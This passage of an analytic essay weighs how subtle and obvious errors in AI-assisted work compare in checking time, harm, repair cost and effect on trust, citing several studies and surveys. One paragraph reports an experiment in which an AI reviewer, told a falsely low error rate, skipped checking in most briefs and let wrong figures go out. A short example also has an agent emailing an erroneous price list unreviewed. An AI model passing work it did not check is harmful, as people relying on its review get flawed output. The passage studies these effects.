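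| 1 minute | 4.1 minutes | 0.17% | 6.1 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 18.3 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 21.6 minutes | 3.39% | 42.6 minutes |

The hardest errors to find cost seven times as much as the easiest ones. Checking time makes up at least half the cost in every row, so subtle errors are expensive even for a team that catches most of them.

In this model, as long as checking is worthwhile, the share of drafts with an undetected error equals q₀, regardless of how often the language model makes mistakes. A more accurate language model lets the worker check less, but just as many errors get through. Further improvement reduces the number of undetected errors only once the error rate falls below q₀ and the worker stops checking.

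These results rest on the strong assumptions that the worker knows the error rate, each draft contains at most one important error, and enough checking will reveal any error. The last is doubtful for an omission, or for a claim that none of the worker's sources can settle. Lijo also finds that the formula for checking time fails if detection doesn't follow this curve.

### How much harm each error does

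Given the detection rates Nahar and colleagues measured, the argument depends heavily on whether subtle errors do as much harm as obvious ones. Small departures from the truth often do little harm. If a checklist gives a torque of 37 newton metres instead of 36, hardly any technicians will notice, and the bolts will probably be fine. A torque of 360 would look wrong to many technicians, but one who followed it could snap the bolt. When harm grows with distance from the truth, an obvious error does more damage if it gets through. But harm doesn't always grow that way, as the one-word difference between taking methotrexate weekly and daily shows.

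Lijo calculates how large a loss would have to be to cancel out the time a tool saves, rather than assuming one. He applies this to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without GPT-4 answered correctly 84.5 percent of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60 percent of the time.

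GPT-4 therefore saved 11.5 minutes per task but led to 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred tasks. Dividing 11.5 by 0.245 gives about 47 minutes, so GPT-4 saved time overall only if each extra wrong answer took less than that to put right. (The similarity to the 47.5 minutes above is a coincidence.) Correcting a wrong colour on a slide would take less time than that, but putting right bad advice that a client had followed could easily take more.

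### Damage before anyone looks

An obvious error can do its damage before anyone reads it. Suppose an agent emails a price list to 2,000 customers, offering a £900 laptop for £9. Anyone who checked the list would spot the mistake, but the agent sends it without human review, so the company bears the whole loss.

An obvious error in code can be safer than a subtle one if it makes the program crash, because a stopped program can't act on a wrong result, while one that fails silently keeps running. But a crash halfway through a series of payments could leave some people paid and others not.

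*When Should Users Check?* (2025) measured a milder version of the problem with agents that carried out tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Users who checked the work at intermediate points finished 13.5 percent sooner than those who checked only at the end, saving about 36 seconds per task. Checking along the way saved about 29 percent of the time when the error came early, because users had less work to diagnose and redo, but it made the task 4.5 percent longer when the error came late. Users in this experiment could redo the faulty steps, which isn't possible once an agent has sent an email.

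### The cost of late repair

Someone may also catch a subtle error after the first reader misses it but before it causes a loss. Many software engineers believe that errors become far more expensive to fix the longer they go unnoticed. If so, subtle errors are expensive even when they never cause a loss.

Suppose people catch 30 percent of subtle errors immediately and the rest later, and that the errors do no harm in the meantime. An immediate repair takes 5 minutes. If a late repair takes 100 times as long, the expected repair time for a subtle error is 0.30 × 5 + 0.70 × 500 = 351.5 minutes. If a late repair takes 1.5 times as long, the expected time is 6.75 minutes. For an obvious error that people catch immediately 95 percent of the time, the corresponding times are about 30 and 5 minutes. The expected repair time for a subtle error is therefore about 12 times that for an obvious one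 with the first multiplier, and about 1.3 times with the second.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation for the large multipliers to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or his related work. Boehm's curve, based on data from large systems of the 1970s, shows repair costs for larger projects rising a hundredfold before the software reaches its users. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine estimates as study results, but only one came from real project data, and four were fictitious examples.

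Menzies and colleagues then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 in which developers had logged how long they spent on defects. The median repair time for a coding error was 10 minutes when found in code review and 16 minutes when found in acceptance testing, the last stage before release. For requirements errors, the median rose from 13 minutes at the first review to 24 minutes in system testing. Even at the 90th percentile, repair time for requirements errors rose only about threefold, from 42 to 126 minutes. Almost none of the differences were statistically significant.

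The study is good evidence against a general rule that late repair costs many times more, but it can't rule out large increases in some settings. The data end before delivery, so they don't include errors that customers found. Menzies and colleagues reply that earlier studies also reported steep increases before delivery, which didn't appear in their data. But their projects were mostly small, with a median of six people working for 61 days. All of them used a development method that emphasises early reviews and came from the institute where two of the researchers worked. At an earlier series of workshops, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that repairs on large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much after delivery, though they didn't provide the underlying data.

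The study also measured only repair effort. If a medical app gives the wrong dose of insulin, correcting the number may take the same few minutes whether or not a patient has already followed it. The finding is therefore a reason to expect modest values of r, but it has no bearing on L.

Errors in text can also create more work because people copy them. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author writes an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to do the work again. If 30 papers repeat a false reference, someone has to correct all 30, even if each correction takes no longer than the first would have.

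### Trust after an obvious error

The formula treats each error separately, but noticing one error also affects how a person handles the next answer. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a control task with an automated aid that identified faults. The aid's failures affected trust, complacency and automation bias more than its correct recommendations did.

Failures on easy tasks seem especially damaging to trust. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two experiments in which people judged a system less accurate after it made a mistake on an easy task than after one on a hard task. If a chatbot gets a simple sum wrong, its user may lose confidence in everything else it produces, but a subtle error that nobody notices doesn't reduce that confidence.

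Losing some trust in a language model can be useful. In Lijo's model, suppose errors take 5 minutes to find on average and the worker thinks the language model makes a tenth as many as it really does. He seems to save about 12 minutes per draft by checking less, but he loses 33.5 minutes once the extra undetected errors are counted. If he thinks it makes ten times as many errors as it does, he loses only about 7 minutes to unnecessary checking. An obvious error that corrected an overtrusting worker's estimate could therefore save him more time within a few drafts than it took up.

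Lijo tested the effect of excessive trust using an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked figures in short financial briefs against company filings. Thirty percent of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it the rate was 3 percent, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the times given in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work. The reviewer was a model following explicit instructions about these times, so the experiment doesn't show that people would react the same way.

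But people who lose trust may abandon a useful tool. In the experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a human who made the same mistake.

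Abandoning a tool can do more harm than trusting it too much. Lijo imagines an analyst who needs 90 minutes to write a brief by hand, or 34 minutes to check and correct a model's draft. If one absurd error made her stop using the model, she would lose 56 minutes on every brief. The participants in *Algorithm Aversion* had to choose one forecaster or the other, so they couldn't respond to a mistake by checking the algorithm more carefully. Chatbot users might be less likely to give up on the tool because they do have that option.

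### How long people spend checking and repairing

The most direct measurement comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recorded developers' screens and labelled what the developers were doing about every ten seconds. Their analysis covered 84 hours of recordings. Developers who could use AI spent 9 percent of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output, which is about 11 minutes of a two-hour task. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the model's suggestions.

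The developers also reported how long they spent on corrections after a colleague reviewed their work. Lijo calculates that this averaged 14.9 minutes when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they couldn't, but the difference could be due to chance. All these figures are based on tools from early 2025, which are now well out of date.

Checking takes a larger share of the time for other kinds of professional work. *GDPval* (2025) compares models with industry experts on tasks from the experts' own fields. Lijo reports that an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's version. If an expert reviewed everything, even a model that produced perfect work instantly would make the process at most 3.7 times as fast. Experts spent those 109 minutes grading the work for the study, and reviewing a draft for a client might take more or less time.

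Surveys give much higher repair times. In August and September 2025, BetterUp, a company that sells services to employers, and Stanford researchers surveyed 1,150 American desk workers about "workslop", poor AI-generated work that people receive from others in their organisation. Respondents estimated that they spent 1 hour and 51 minutes dealing with each instance, about 20 minutes more than they would have spent if the sender had done the work without AI. If repairing an error took 1 hour and 51 minutes, the subtle error in the first example would cost only 3.3 times as much as the obvious one, instead of 12 times. But an instance of workslop can be a whole report with many faults.

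Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Zapier of more than 1,100 Americans who use AI at work. Fifty-eight percent said they spent at least three hours a week revising or redoing AI output, and 35 percent said five hours or more. Both surveys rely on people's own estimates, which can be badly wrong. The developers in the study by Becker and colleagues thought AI had made them 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower.

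A short checking time can also mean that nobody checked. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in its sample of open-source projects, most AI-assisted code changes were closed without an explicit review. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) describes hackathon participants who preferred to review AI-generated code in small pieces but accepted larger pieces with less careful checking when time ran short.

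None of these measurements separates subtle errors from obvious ones. Repair times include only errors that somebody found, so a tool whose errors all went unnoticed would appear to need no repair time. Lijo recommends having independent auditors check finished work done with and without AI, without knowing which is which, and reporting the remaining errors alongside the time saved.
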